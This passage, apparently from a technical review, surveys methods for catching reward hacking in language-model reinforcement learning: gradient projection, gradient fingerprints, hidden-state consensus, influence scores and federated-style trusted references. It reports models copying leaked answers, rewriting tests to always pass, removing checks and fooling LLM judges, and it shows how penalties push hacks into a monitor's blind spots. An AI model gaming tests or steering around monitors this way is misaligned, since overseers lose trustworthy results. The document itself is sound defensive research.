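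With ordinary training, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps, and by the end of the second pass through the training problems the model could no longer solve problems without the leaked answer. With rank 1, the proxy reward did not reach that level in 400 steps. With ranks 5 and 10, it did so after about 200 steps, so allowing more directions also lets more of the hack through.

The method improves stability much more than peak performance. A developer with a reliable test could stop ordinary training at its peak and get 0.505, compared with 0.541 for the best projection. The method is more valuable when nobody can tell in time that hacking has begun. Deng, Huang and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it covers one model and one loophole.

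Gradient regularisation does better in other settings. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with a language model as the judge. True accuracy was 1.9% without regularisation, 55.5% with a penalty for drifting from the initial model, and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. The policy fooled the judge with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour optima that are flat but wrong. Copying a leaked answer may be one such optimum, because it works on every prompt.

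### Blocking hacks without blocking learning

A method can prevent hacking by keeping the model from changing much. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports coding experiments in which the hack rate reached 49.8% without regularisation. A stronger penalty for drifting from the initial model suppressed the hacks, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, so the policy had learned little. Flat curves like those of rank 1 should be checked for this failure to learn. Comparing them with training on the same problems with the loophole closed would show how much legitimate learning the projection prevents.

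Supervised training may not supply the right directions. Cai and colleagues found that in supervised fine-tuning, no single direction dominated the parameter changes, the parameters did not move in a straight line, and the changes were 10 to 100 times as large as in reinforcement learning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards avoids a model's most influential weights, while supervised fine-tuning targets them.

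The reference direction may be more useful if it is computed from the checkpoint at which reinforcement learning begins. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared supervised updates with the reinforcement-learning updates that followed them in 12 cases. The two were nearly at right angles, and in six cases the second update slightly reversed the first. The updates were considerably more alike when supervised and reinforcement-learning runs started separately from the same base model.

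None of this rules out the projection, because it restricts only output directions. Two changes u v_1ᵀ and u v_2ᵀ are orthogonal as matrices whenever v_1 and v_2 are orthogonal, yet they share the output direction u. The true reward of 0.541 also suggests that the trusted directions still allow useful learning.

A less restrictive option is to remove only what directly opposes the reference. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, do this for supervised fine-tuning on data that may contain harmful examples. If the gradient g has a negative dot product with a trusted gradient g_0, they replace it with

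g′ = g − (g · g_0 / ‖g_0‖²) g_0

and otherwise leave it alone. They then add the trusted gradient, which comes from 100 safety examples. When a quarter of the data was harmful, 4.2% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.5% when the trusted examples were simply mixed in. Accuracy on the intended task hardly changed.

In the three-direction example, this rule would keep all of u, but it would also keep all of h, because the hack's gradient does not oppose r. Yi and colleagues could rely on opposition because harmful answers directly contradict safety training. Even so, the cosine was only −0.16 when all the data were harmful, and 0.02 when none were. A single rollout's gradient is much noisier than a dataset average, so a difference this small would be hard to see in individual rollouts.

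### Where the clean data come from

In federated learning, clean data can be easy to collect. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its keyboard to create such a dataset, and Perifanis and Pavlidis kept part of the data from an earlier stage of training. For a policy, the data needed depends on how the developer computes the reference. A supervised reference needs correct worked solutions. A reference from reinforcement learning needs only problems with a reward that the policy cannot hack, for example because the tests run where it cannot change them. Either way, the problems should cover the skills that training is meant to improve, or a rollout will score lower for using those skills.

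Unlike a supervised reference, a reinforcement-learning reference can also point away from the hack. This happens if the policy sometimes tries the hack on trusted problems, where the hack fails and those rollouts get negative advantages. In the three-direction example, the reference might become 0.8r − 0.6h. The honest rollout then has a cosine of 0.64, while the hack's is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so FLTrust would give the hacks no weight and keep both r and u. This only works if the trusted problems resemble the hackable ones closely enough for the policy to try the same hack, and if the program recomputes the reference as the policy changes.

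Trusted rewards stop providing a reference direction once the policy hacks in every rollout on the trusted problems, because all the rewards are then equally low. They also provide no direction if the problems are too hard for the policy to solve. Worked solutions still provide one in both cases, so a developer might keep some in reserve even when the main reference comes from trusted rewards.

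## Scoring individual rollouts from gradients or hidden states

A trusted reference can reshape a whole update, but a filter that drops or reweights rollouts needs a score for each one. Researchers have computed these scores from gradients and from hidden states. The methods differ most in how they identify the intended behaviour. Gradient fingerprints rely on a judge who reads a few examples, consensus methods on the majority, and influence scores on a chosen objective.

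### Gradient fingerprints

Wang and colleagues designed Gradient Fingerprint, or GRIFT, for hacks that do not show in the text. In their mathematics problems with leaked answers, a model can copy the answer and write plausible working around it. GRIFT assumes that copying and solving involve different internal computations and therefore produce different gradients. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on all the responses and measure how similar the hidden states are before and after each layer. Keep the five layers with the lowest cosine similarity, since these change the representation most.
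2. Attach LoRA adapters to those layers. These are small added matrices that stand in for changes to the layer's own weights. Compute the gradient of each response's log-probability with respect to the adapters only.
3. Multiply each gradient by a fixed random matrix, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers and roughly preserves the angles between gradients.
4. Scale the result to length 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
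5. Split the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each one to the nearer of two cluster averages, called centroids.
6. Have a judge read the 16 responses nearest each centroid. The cluster with more honest-looking examples becomes the honest cluster, and the other becomes the hack cluster.

The judge in the experiments was GPT-5.3, which did not know what the loophole was. If d⁺ and d⁻ are a fingerprint's squared distances to the honest and hack centroids, the response's score is

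S = exp(−d⁻) / (exp(−d⁺) + exp(−d⁻))

A score near 1 means the response is likely a hack. The fingerprint doesn't depend on the advantage, so two responses with the same text have the same fingerprint even if their rewards differ.

In the earlier group of 16, the best split into two clusters puts the two hacks in one cluster, because they share a direction, and the honest success in the other with the failures. This is better than most robust aggregation rules achieve.

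The labelling step is relative, however, so it always labels one cluster as the hack cluster, even if the batch contains no hacks. If the group had two similar successes and a single hack, the successes would form the small cluster. The judge would find that cluster entirely honest, and the method would then flag the 13 honest failures along with the hack. A developer could avoid this by also requiring a minimum share of hacks among the inspected examples.

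### How well fingerprints detect hacks

For mathematics and code, Wang and colleagues counted a response as a hack if its answer was right when the leaked hint was correct and wrong when they changed the hint to an incorrect one. They compared GRIFT with two text-based methods. One was a monitor, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters (32 billion for code) that read and judged each response. The other was TRACE, from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, which cuts the reasoning short at several points and makes the model answer immediately. If the model gets the reward after very little reasoning, it probably used a shortcut.

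The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 100%.

| Task | Loophole | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (BigMath), early steps | Leaked answer | 67–77% | At most 53% | At most 43% |
| Code (APPS) | Leaked hint | About 80% | About 60% | About 10% |
| Logic (AR-LSAT) | Guessing among a few options | About 80% | About 60% | About 40% |

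The monitors were modest models by current standards, and Wang and colleagues do not present them as the best that prompting can do. The AR-LSAT result also concerns something slightly different from reward hacking, because GPT-5 labelled a response a hack if it reached the right option through faulty reasoning. Many such responses are honest attempts that happened to be correct, and a filter for hacks might be meant to keep them.

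On mathematics, Wang and colleagues also tested whether simpler representations would do as well as gradients.

| Method | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIFT | 77% | 76% | 67% | 16% |
| Clusters of hidden states from the same layers | 65% | 66% | 61% | 20% |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 58% | 58% | 50% | 15% |
| Linear classifier on hidden states | 49% | 49% | 49% | 52% |

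Gradients detected hacks better than hidden states did while hacks were still spreading. By step 20, about 92% of responses were hacks and every clustering method failed. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it splits the hacks across both clusters when nearly every response is a hack. Wang and colleagues reasonably argue that detection matters less by then. But the same tendency could cause trouble when hacks are very rare, which is when a filter would be most useful. On AR-LSAT, a third cluster had appeared by step 25, and two clusters no longer fitted the data well.

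The clusters were far from pure even when the method worked. On code, the judge rated nearly all the inspected examples from the honest cluster as honest, but the changed-hint test confirmed only 55% to 59% of the whole cluster as honest. A filter that dropped the hack cluster would have let many hacks through. On mathematics at step 10, about a third of the hack cluster was honest, so dropping it would also have discarded useful data.

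### Fine-tuning on the responses that pass

Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores were good enough for selecting training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before reward hacking became dominant, sampled new responses to the training problems, and kept those with correct answers. They then filtered these responses using the scores and used the remaining ones for supervised fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on the true task.

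| Training | BigMath | Code | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole, no filter | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Checkpoint where fine-tuning began | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

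Of the filters tested, GRIFT gave the best result on all three tasks. On BigMath, 88% of the responses it selected passed the changed-hint test, compared with 71% of TRACE's. Fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection closed just over a third of the gap between the starting checkpoint and clean training on BigMath, and about a fifth on code. Fine-tuning on the other two selections made the model worse at code than the starting checkpoint, so using a weak filter can be worse than stopping early.

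These experiments filtered once, at a fixed checkpoint. A filter inside reinforcement learning would have to cluster and label again as the policy changed, and any hacks it missed would affect the next batch.

### A consensus built from hidden states

GEOALIGN, the method from Zhou and colleagues, uses hidden states and needs neither a judge nor a separate gradient for each rollout. It takes every pair of rollouts for the same prompt that earned different rewards. Let h_w and h_l be the model's last-layer hidden states at the final token of the higher-reward and lower-reward responses. The difference h_w − h_l, scaled to length 1, is a direction u from the lower-reward response to the higher-reward one.

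These raw directions are scattered, because two responses also differ in wording and style. A small network called the projector therefore maps each u to a new vector v, also of length 1. At each training step, the program trains the projector together with a temporary linear classifier to distinguish u from its reverse, −u. It then computes a consensus direction for the whole batch:

c = Σ (r_w − r_l) v, scaled to length 1

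Pairs with a bigger reward difference get more weight. A pair's deviation is 1 − cos(v, c), which is 0 if the pair points the same way as the consensus, 1 if it is at right angles, and 2 if it points the opposite way. A rollout's score is the summed deviation of every pair it belongs to, whether as the better or the worse response.

Most scores lie close together, and a few are much higher. The program flags the rollouts with these high scores and replaces each with a copy of an unflagged rollout for the same prompt. Half the time, it copies the unflagged rollout with the highest reward. Otherwise, it copies one of the others at random.

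Zhou and colleagues tested this on two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.8% to 40.4% for the smaller model and from 54.8% to 55.9% for the larger. On dialogue, an outside language model scored the responses from 0 to 1, and the average score rose from 0.835 to 0.889 for the smaller model and from 0.867 to 0.889 for the larger.

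The gain on mathematics is fragile. Zhou and colleagues tried five thresholds for flagging rollouts with the smaller model, and four left accuracy within 0.3 percentage points of ordinary GRPO. When they repeated the flagged rollouts instead of replacing them, accuracy fell only from 39.8% to 39.7%, so the flagged rollouts cannot have been very harmful. Dropping them gave 39.4%, slightly worse than leaving them in.

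### Random errors and coherent hacks

Zhou and colleagues also corrupted some of the rewards. They flipped the rewards of a random 5% of rollouts in the mathematics task. For dialogue, they corrupted 5% or 10% of rewards by giving below-average responses the highest reward in their group and above-average responses the lowest.

| Test on the smaller model | GRPO, clean | GRPO, corrupted | GEOALIGN, clean | GEOALIGN, corrupted |
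|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy, 5% | 39.8% | 37.0% | 40.4% | 38.2% |
| Dialogue reward, 5% | 0.0839 | 0.0826 | 0.0848 | 0.0833 |
| Dialogue reward, 10% | 0.0839 | 0.0808 | 0.0848 | 0.0820 |

GEOALIGN had the best result in each test, but corruption lowered its scores nearly as much as GRPO's, and slightly more on dialogue at 5% corruption. Its lead there comes mostly from scoring higher without corruption. The dialogue scores come from the reward model used in training, so they would not show whether a policy had learned to fool that model.

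The corrupted rollouts tended to have high deviation scores. Random errors are the easiest kind to detect this way. If a flipped reward makes a failed response count as better than a correct one, the difference between their hidden states is reversed, so it stands out against the many pairs with correct rewards.

Reward hacks lack this property. They exploit what *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty reward programs, calls systematic errors, which the policy can learn to trigger repeatedly. The resulting differences between hidden states are therefore likely to be consistent with one another.

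Counting the errors that a filter catches can also be misleading. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared two repairs to a reward program. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, but the true accuracy after training differed by up to 38 percentage points. A filter could catch most errors in a batch and still miss the kind that spreads during training.

### When the honest success is the outlier

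The group of 16, with two hacks, one honest success and 13 failures, shows how a consensus can fail. Suppose the hidden state of a hack differs from that of a failure along a direction h, and the hidden state of the honest success differs from that of a failure along a direction u, orthogonal to h. We can ignore the projector and the differences between failures for now.

The two hacks form 26 pairs with the failures, and the honest success forms 13. Every pair has the same reward difference, so the consensus is proportional to 26h + 13u, or 0.89h + 0.45u when scaled to length 1. A hack therefore has a cosine of 0.89 with the consensus and the honest success has 0.45, which makes the honest success the outlier.

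If GEOALIGN flags the group's only correct solution, the group loses it, and the replacement makes matters worse. The unflagged rollout with the highest reward is now a hack, so the program copies a hack into the empty place with a probability of about 54% and a failure otherwise.

Summing the deviations adds to the problem. The honest success is in 13 pairs and each failure is in only three, so rare successes score higher simply because they are compared more often. Zhou and colleagues tried averaging instead, but accuracy on mathematics fell to 39.5%.

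The real consensus covers the whole batch, so it may still point towards honest work if hacks are common on one prompt and rare on the others. But hacks resemble one another, so they can pull the consensus towards them even when they are a minority. Suppose the honest pairs are spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions, while all hacks share one. Once hacks make up more than one eleventh of the pairs, or about 9%, they are closer to the consensus than the honest pairs are. With a hack rate of 5% and an honest success rate of 10%, hacks already make up about a third of rewarded rollouts.

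The learned projector could change this outcome in either direction. It learns to recognise which response in a pair has the higher reward, and this gives it no reason to separate a hack from a correct solution with the same reward. It may therefore map h and u to nearly the same direction, in which case neither the honest success nor the hacks would be filtered out. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, almost 90% of the projected directions had a cosine above 0.8 with the consensus, although the raw ones were widely scattered. If the projector instead fits the more common kind of improvement first, the rare honest success remains an outlier. The projector may never learn the rare kind, because it trains for at most 50 steps per batch and stops early once it reaches a target accuracy on held-out pairs (95% for mathematics).

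To test whether their method suppresses unusual solutions, Zhou and colleagues sampled many answers to hard competition problems. As the number of samples increased, the chance of at least one correct answer grew at least as fast as it did under GRPO. This is good evidence that the method doesn't suppress unusual solutions in ordinary training, but a batch with more hacks than legitimate solutions would be a harder test.

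### Scoring rollouts by their influence

An influence score estimates whether a training example helps or harms some objective. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) introduced such scores to online reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own training data. If f is the objective and g_i is example i's gradient, the score is the dot product ∇f · g_i. A negative score means a small step along g_i would lower f.

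Hu and colleagues use the current batch to define f because collecting separate data would take too many resources. Their objective is the average log-probability of the batch's actions, weighted by advantage. Before the first update on a batch, the gradient of this objective is the ordinary average update g, and each example's score is g · g_i. The filter drops some or all of the examples with negative scores.

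On control and navigation tasks, training with this filter matched the standard method in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Hu and colleagues also trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to write less toxic text. The filter removed about half the data in each round, and training still took less than half as many rounds. Toxicity also fell according to a second detector that had not supplied the rewards.

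In a simple grid game, the most harmful examples typically had very inaccurate advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign. An average over the whole batch can expose these errors because they are mostly unrelated to each other. But a hack's advantage is calculated accurately from a wrong reward, and the hacks themselves help determine g.

The table shows the three methods applied to the group of 16. GRIFT and influence use the simplified gradients, and GEOALIGN uses the hidden-state directions without the projector.

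| Score | Each hack | Honest success | Each failure | What the method would target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIFT, high means a hack | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.26 | The hacks |
| GEOALIGN, high means an outlier | 1.37 | 7.19 | 0.76 | The honest success |
| Influence on the batch average, negative means harmful | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.01 | Nothing |

The influence filter removes nothing and ranks the hacks as the most useful rollouts, twice as useful as the honest success.

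A trusted objective avoids this circularity. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) replace the batch average with the gradient that makes human-written solutions more likely. They drop every rollout with a negative score and weight the others in proportion to their scores. With a one-billion-parameter model, 46.1% of responses on school mathematics were correct, compared with 40.3% under ordinary PPO. Across five models and three baselines, the improvement was statistically significant in 36 of 45 comparisons.

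Shu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check the reasoning behind correct answers for false logic, nonsense and skipped steps. Its labels matched human labels in 93 of 100 sampled cases. These faults were more common among responses with negative scores, though some responses with positive scores had them too. This suggests that a trusted reference can catch some undeserved rewards. It needs a fair amount of data, since their reference set was often about a tenth the size of the training set. As with FLTrust, a hack made mostly of ordinary working code could still get a positive score.

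### Effects that appear only later

A score from one round of training can fail to predict an example's eventual effect. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found actions in a simulated moon landing that appeared harmful at first but helped after several more rounds. Their method estimates how removing an example would change the policy at the end of a longer stretch of training.

In tests that removed sets of examples and retrained, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was about 0.2 on two simulated robots, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a standard score that ignores later training. Accounting for later training therefore helps, but even then the scores only weakly predict the effect of removing data.

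A filter based on these estimates trains for up to five rounds, removes the examples estimated to be most harmful, and repeats the training without them. On six control tasks, it needed 43% fewer rollouts on average than ordinary training to reach the same performance. It also reduced toxicity faster than Hu and colleagues' filter.

For speed, the filter ignores how an update changes which rollouts the policy generates next. Liu and colleagues found that including this effect made almost no difference over two rounds, but they note that this may not hold elsewhere. It probably doesn't hold for reward hacking, because a hack does much of its damage by leading the policy to generate more hacks. The filter also uses the policy at the end of each stretch as its reference. If the reward is hackable, that policy may have learned the hack, and the scores would then favour rollouts that use it.

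### Do gradient scores find the responsible rollouts?

A score can look accurate because it tracks something simpler. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested this by planting a behaviour with a known cause. Nautiyal first showed a 1.5-billion-parameter model ten examples linking the made-up word "frobnitz" to the made-up reply "QZXBT". During the first 200 steps of GRPO, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus for containing the reply. In a similar earlier run, retraining without the rollouts that had earned the bonus made the behaviour less common, while retraining without the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

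Standard influence methods picked out the responsible training steps at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking steps by the length of their gradients, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well. The bonus made rewards differ within groups that otherwise would often have had no gradient, so long gradients marked the steps where it was active.

Nautiyal then compared rollouts within a group, after adjusting for each response's probability under the model. The table shows how often each score ranked a rollout with the planted behaviour above one without it, where chance is 50%.

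| Score | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 49% | 62% | 63% |
| Gradient length | 73% | 52% | 74% |

Neither score worked in all three runs, which differed only in their random seeds. On a fresh sample of responses from the second run's model, the figure for direction fell from 62% to 53%. A developer who tested a gradient score on a single run could have concluded either that it worked or that it didn't.

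This does not refute GRIFT. Nautiyal studied one artificial behaviour when 82% to 93% of responses already showed it, which is close to the range where GRIFT also fails. GRIFT scales its gradients to length 1, and Wang and colleagues found no clear difference in text length between hacks and honest responses, but they did not compare the responses' probabilities. If hacks are simply more probable under the policy than honest attempts, a score that takes much less compute might work as well, so a developer should compare these probabilities before relying on fingerprints.

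The planted behaviour was easier to see in the gradients of individual tokens than in the gradient of a whole response, where the many ordinary tokens obscured it. In all three runs, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens had a cosine between 0.11 and 0.30 with a reference computed from the same reply in real responses. This is some evidence for filtering tokens rather than whole rollouts, though Nautiyal's reference depended on knowing which tokens to look for.

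## Testing the filter against a policy that adapts

Most of the detection results so far come from rollouts that a policy had already produced. In training, the filter's decisions also change the policy that produces the next batch, so a filter that catches 95% of hacks early may catch far fewer later. This problem is worse in federated learning, because an attacker can study the defence and design updates to get past it.

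### The room that a rule leaves

An adaptive attacker facing a federated defence sends the most damaging contribution that the aggregation rule will accept. For example, the attacker keeps its vector under the length limit if the rule rejects long vectors. Against a rule that tests direction, it keeps the vector partly aligned with the trusted direction and does the damage in other directions.

A cosine test leaves a lot of room for this because it measures only agreement with the reference, not the part of an update perpendicular to it. A stricter threshold helps only until it starts to reject honest clients, whose updates also have perpendicular parts. In the sketch experiments by Perifanis and Pavlidis, honest clients' trust scores averaged about 0.4. A threshold that accepts an update with that score also accepts a malicious one whose perpendicular part is 92% as long as the whole update.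 In a model with d parameters, that part can point in any of the d − 1 perpendicular directions.

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on the damage in a single round. Let ∇F be the true gradient and g_0 the gradient that the server computes from its root dataset. However many clients are malicious, FLTrust's output g satisfies

‖g − ∇F‖ ≤ 3‖g_0 − ∇F‖ + 2‖∇F‖

A perfect reference removes only the first term. The second term is somewhat larger than necessary, because g is never longer than g_0 and never more than 90 degrees from it in direction. With a perfect reference, the distance therefore cannot exceed √2 ‖∇F‖, which still allows an update almost perpendicular to the right direction.

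Rules that compare contributions with each other have a similar weakness. They have to accept honest variation, so they also accept a bias of about the same size. Suppose honest gradients vary along some direction with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of the gradients in a batch of 256 carry an extra push of 1 along it. No single gradient looks unusual. The push moves the average by 0.1, while random variation typically moves it by about 0.06, so even the average looks fairly normal. After 100 rounds, though, the pushes add up to 10, while the random errors add up to only about 0.6 because they partly cancel.

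Whether a bias keeps growing depends on the loss. Cao and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which pulls the model back towards the best parameters in every round. If that pull removed a tenth of the accumulated error per round, a bias that added 0.1 per round could never build up beyond 1. Reward hacking tends to compound instead, because rewarded hacks make further hacks more likely.

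### FLTrust against an attack designed for it

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust in 2020 against an attacker who knew its aggregation rule, the server's update and every client's update. In each round, the attacker searched for the malicious updates that would do most to reverse the combined update. FLTrust withstood the attack until malicious clients made up roughly 40% to 60% of the total, depending on the dataset.

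The attack may not have been very strong. The search for it started from an existing attack on the trimmed mean, and with 20% malicious clients the two attacks produced the same error, to the nearest percentage point, on each of the six datasets. Either FLTrust left little room for a stronger attack or the search failed to find one. The same search was effective against a variant that includes the server's own update in the average, raising the error on digits to 94%, compared with 10% for the older attack. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on FLTrust may exist.

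The tailored attack did much more damage when the root dataset was unrepresentative. The table compares error rates under this attack with those under the most damaging of three existing attacks.

| Dataset | Root dataset | No attack | Existing attacks | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | Representative | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| Tissue images | 60% from one class | 13% | 20% | 89% |
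| Phone sensors | Representative | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Phone sensors | 80% from one class | 7% | 14% | 48% |

With the skewed root datasets, FLTrust still looked acceptable under the existing attacks. A developer who tested only those attacks would have missed how much the skewed data had weakened it.

A later paper, *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025), argues that adaptive attackers can systematically exploit FLTrust because it relies on a fixed measure of similarity and judges each round separately. The attackers in Perifanis and Pavlidis's tests did not adapt. With 30% malicious clients, a mislabelling attack succeeded 0.8% of the time under FLTrust, compared with 12.6% under plain averaging, and FLTrust did not reduce accuracy when every client was honest. But the success rate of the "donut" backdoor described earlier was still rising slowly under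 FLTrust when training ended.

Results like these are hard to compare across papers. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2025) points out that researchers often test defences against either poisoned data or poisoned updates, but not both. It therefore brings more than 32 attacks and defences into one benchmark. Reward hacks are closer to poisoned data, so a defence's record against poisoned updates is weak evidence of how it will handle reward hacks.

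### How a filter selects for the hacks it misses

Hacks can get around a filter even if the policy knows nothing about it. Suppose a rollout earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and the average reward for the prompt, which serves as the baseline, is b. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a rewarded rollout has an advantage of 1 − b. A dropped rollout contributes nothing to the update. Its effective advantage is 0, as if its reward had equalled b. If a type of hack always earns the reward and passes the filter with probability w, its expected advantage is

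w · (1 − b) + (1 − w) · 0 = w(1 − b)

The filter therefore works like a change to the reward that favours the hacks it misses most often. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* makes the related point that weakening the updates from flagged rollouts lets the monitor act indirectly as a reward signal.

Natural policy gradient turns these advantages into growth rates. In its simplest form, each step multiplies the probability of a behaviour by exp(step size × advantage), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If t is the sum of the step sizes so far, a hack type with initial share p_0 has a share roughly proportional to

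p_0 · exp(w(1 − b)t)

For example, hold b fixed at 0.3. One hack makes up 4% of rollouts and the filter catches it 95% of the time, so w is 0.05 and the growth rate is 0.035. Another makes up only 0.1%, but the filter never catches it, so w is 1 and the growth rate is 0.7. The second overtakes the first when

0.001 · exp(0.7t) = 0.04 · exp(0.035t)

which gives t = ln(40)/0.665, or about 5.5.

| Training time t | Usually caught hacks for each uncaught one | Share of all hacks that the filter catches |
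|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 93% |
| 2.5 | 7.6 | 84% |
| 5.5 | 1.0 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5% |

The filter never changes in this example, yet its recall (the share of hacks it catches) falls from 93% to 5%. A filter that missed 7% of every type of hack would start with the same recall and keep it, because no type would become more common relative to the others. Errors concentrated in one type of hack are therefore more dangerous than random errors.

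Replacing the filter with a penalty does not solve this. If the program sets the reward of flagged rollouts to 0, the expected advantage becomes w − b. The usually caught hack then shrinks at a rate of 0.25, but the uncaught one still grows at 0.7 and takes the lead sooner, at about t = 3.9.

By suppressing one hack, a filter can also make the next one spread faster, because it keeps the baseline b low. If an unfiltered hack earns the reward in 90% of rollouts, b is at least 0.9, and a new hack has an advantage of at most 0.1. If a filter suppresses the first hack and b stays at 0.3, the new hack has an advantage of 0.7.

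Honest success also raises b, which helps here. An honest success has the same advantage as an uncaught hack, so the two grow at the same rate. If 26% of rollouts on a prompt are honest successes at the start and the policy keeps training on that prompt, growth stops as b approaches 1. By then the uncaught hack has grown less than fourfold, to about 0.4%, and it never overtakes the other hack. It can overtake if honest success starts at around 1%, or if the developer keeps replacing solved problems with harder ones and the hack carries over to them.

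The training algorithm also affects the outcome. If the policy has one parameter per behaviour and is trained with ordinary policy gradient, each growth rate is also multiplied by the behaviour's current share, apart from a term common to all behaviours. The hack that the filter usually catches would then grow faster at first, at 0.04 × 0.035 = 0.0014 against 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007. Language models share parameters between behaviours and fit neither description exactly, so the figure of 5.5 illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict when a real run would go wrong.

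Dropping a failed hack also stops the update from discouraging it. An honest failure has an advantage of −b, so the update makes it less likely, but a failed hack that the filter drops has an advantage of 0. A developer can avoid this by dropping flagged rollouts only when their advantage is positive.

### Where the policy falls short of an attacker

Unlike a federated attacker, a policy can only reinforce responses it samples, and these are mostly close to what it already does. At 256 rollouts per step, a hack that occurs in one rollout per thousand appears about once every four steps. A hack that occurs in one rollout per million takes nearly 4,000 steps on average to appear, unless training on something related makes it more likely.

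The policy also may have no information about the filter, and training does not reward damage for its own sake. Worst-case bounds from federated learning are therefore probably too pessimistic about a single step. Over a whole run, however, the selection just described can push the share of hacks above the limit those bounds assume.

### Hacks that moved into the blind spot

The gradient-routing paper, published in October 2026, gives direct evidence of this kind of shift. Its method confines updates from flagged rollouts to parameters that the developer later removes, but the paper also tests penalties and filtering for comparison.

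In the Countdown-Code experiments, Qwen3-8B has to combine a list of numbers into a target value, using each number once. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, so it can cheat by changing the test. The researchers first fine-tuned the model until 4.7% of its responses were hacks, to make its exploration more consistent. The model replaced the test with one that always passes in 2.0% of responses, removed the check that each number appears once in 1.6%, and substituted an easier problem in 0.8%. The monitor flagged every always-passing test and none of the other hacks.

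Without a countermeasure, most responses ended up using a test that always passes. With a penalty on flagged responses, that hack disappeared, but the model removed the number check in about 26% of responses. This had been the most common hack at the start among those the monitor missed. Changing the size of the penalty made no qualitative difference.

The developer would have had little chance of noticing. The researchers also ranked the trained models using only what a developer could measure, the proxy reward minus twice the rate of flagged hacks. Excluding gradient routing, the top-ranked model came from penalty training, and it hacked in 28% of responses.

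The shift also carried over to other coding tasks. The table shows hack rates on LeetCode problems that the researchers modified to let the model edit the tests. None of the models had trained on this version.

| Hack | Before reinforcement learning | No countermeasure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that always pass | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| Hard-coded answers | 8.8% | 31.2% | 28.8% |
| Replaced tests | 1.7% | 7.1% | 9.6% |

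The penalty almost eliminated the type of hack that the monitor flagged in training but had little effect on the others. The average for hard-coded answers is uncertain, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points over three runs.

The paper tests filtering during reinforcement learning only in six toy environments, using SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. In one of them, the model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earns a small bonus for each intensifier, such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but not "indeed". It has a similar blind spot in each of the other environments.

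| Task | Hack | What the monitor misses | Missed hacks before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it more often | Repeats with other words in between | 0.2% |
| Add two numbers | Adding intensifiers | All of them except "indeed" | 2.8% |
| Sort a list | Copying it unsorted | Copies with commas or other marks between entries | 3.3% |
| Answer questions about objects | Adding intensifiers | "Indeed" on its own | 6.4% |
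| Answer questions about cities | Adding intensifiers | All of them except "indeed" | 1.5% |
| Answer questions for a given persona | Adding flattery | Flattery without the word "beautiful" | 2.0% |

With filtering, the models still hacked, but almost only in ways that the monitor missed. Penalties had the same result. The formula predicts this for a filter with w near 0 for some hacks and 1 for others.

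These experiments show that the shift can happen, but the researchers chose environments and monitors for which penalties were known to fail, and they say they did not measure how common such cases are in practice. The missed hacks were also easy for the policy to find. Even the rarest appeared in about one response in 500 before training, so the limits on exploration hardly applied. The monitors were simple rules, and one based on a language model might have less predictable gaps.

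In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of recorded coding attempts, half of them hacks, so the data could not adapt to the filter. Their filter removed a random fifth of the hacks, which left hacks as 44% of the remaining data. This filter and training on everything were the only methods tested that produced a model with a hack rate above roughly 5% on new tasks. Because the filter's errors were random and the policy generated none of the examples, the problem was just the number of hacks left in the data.

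### Policies that reason about their own training

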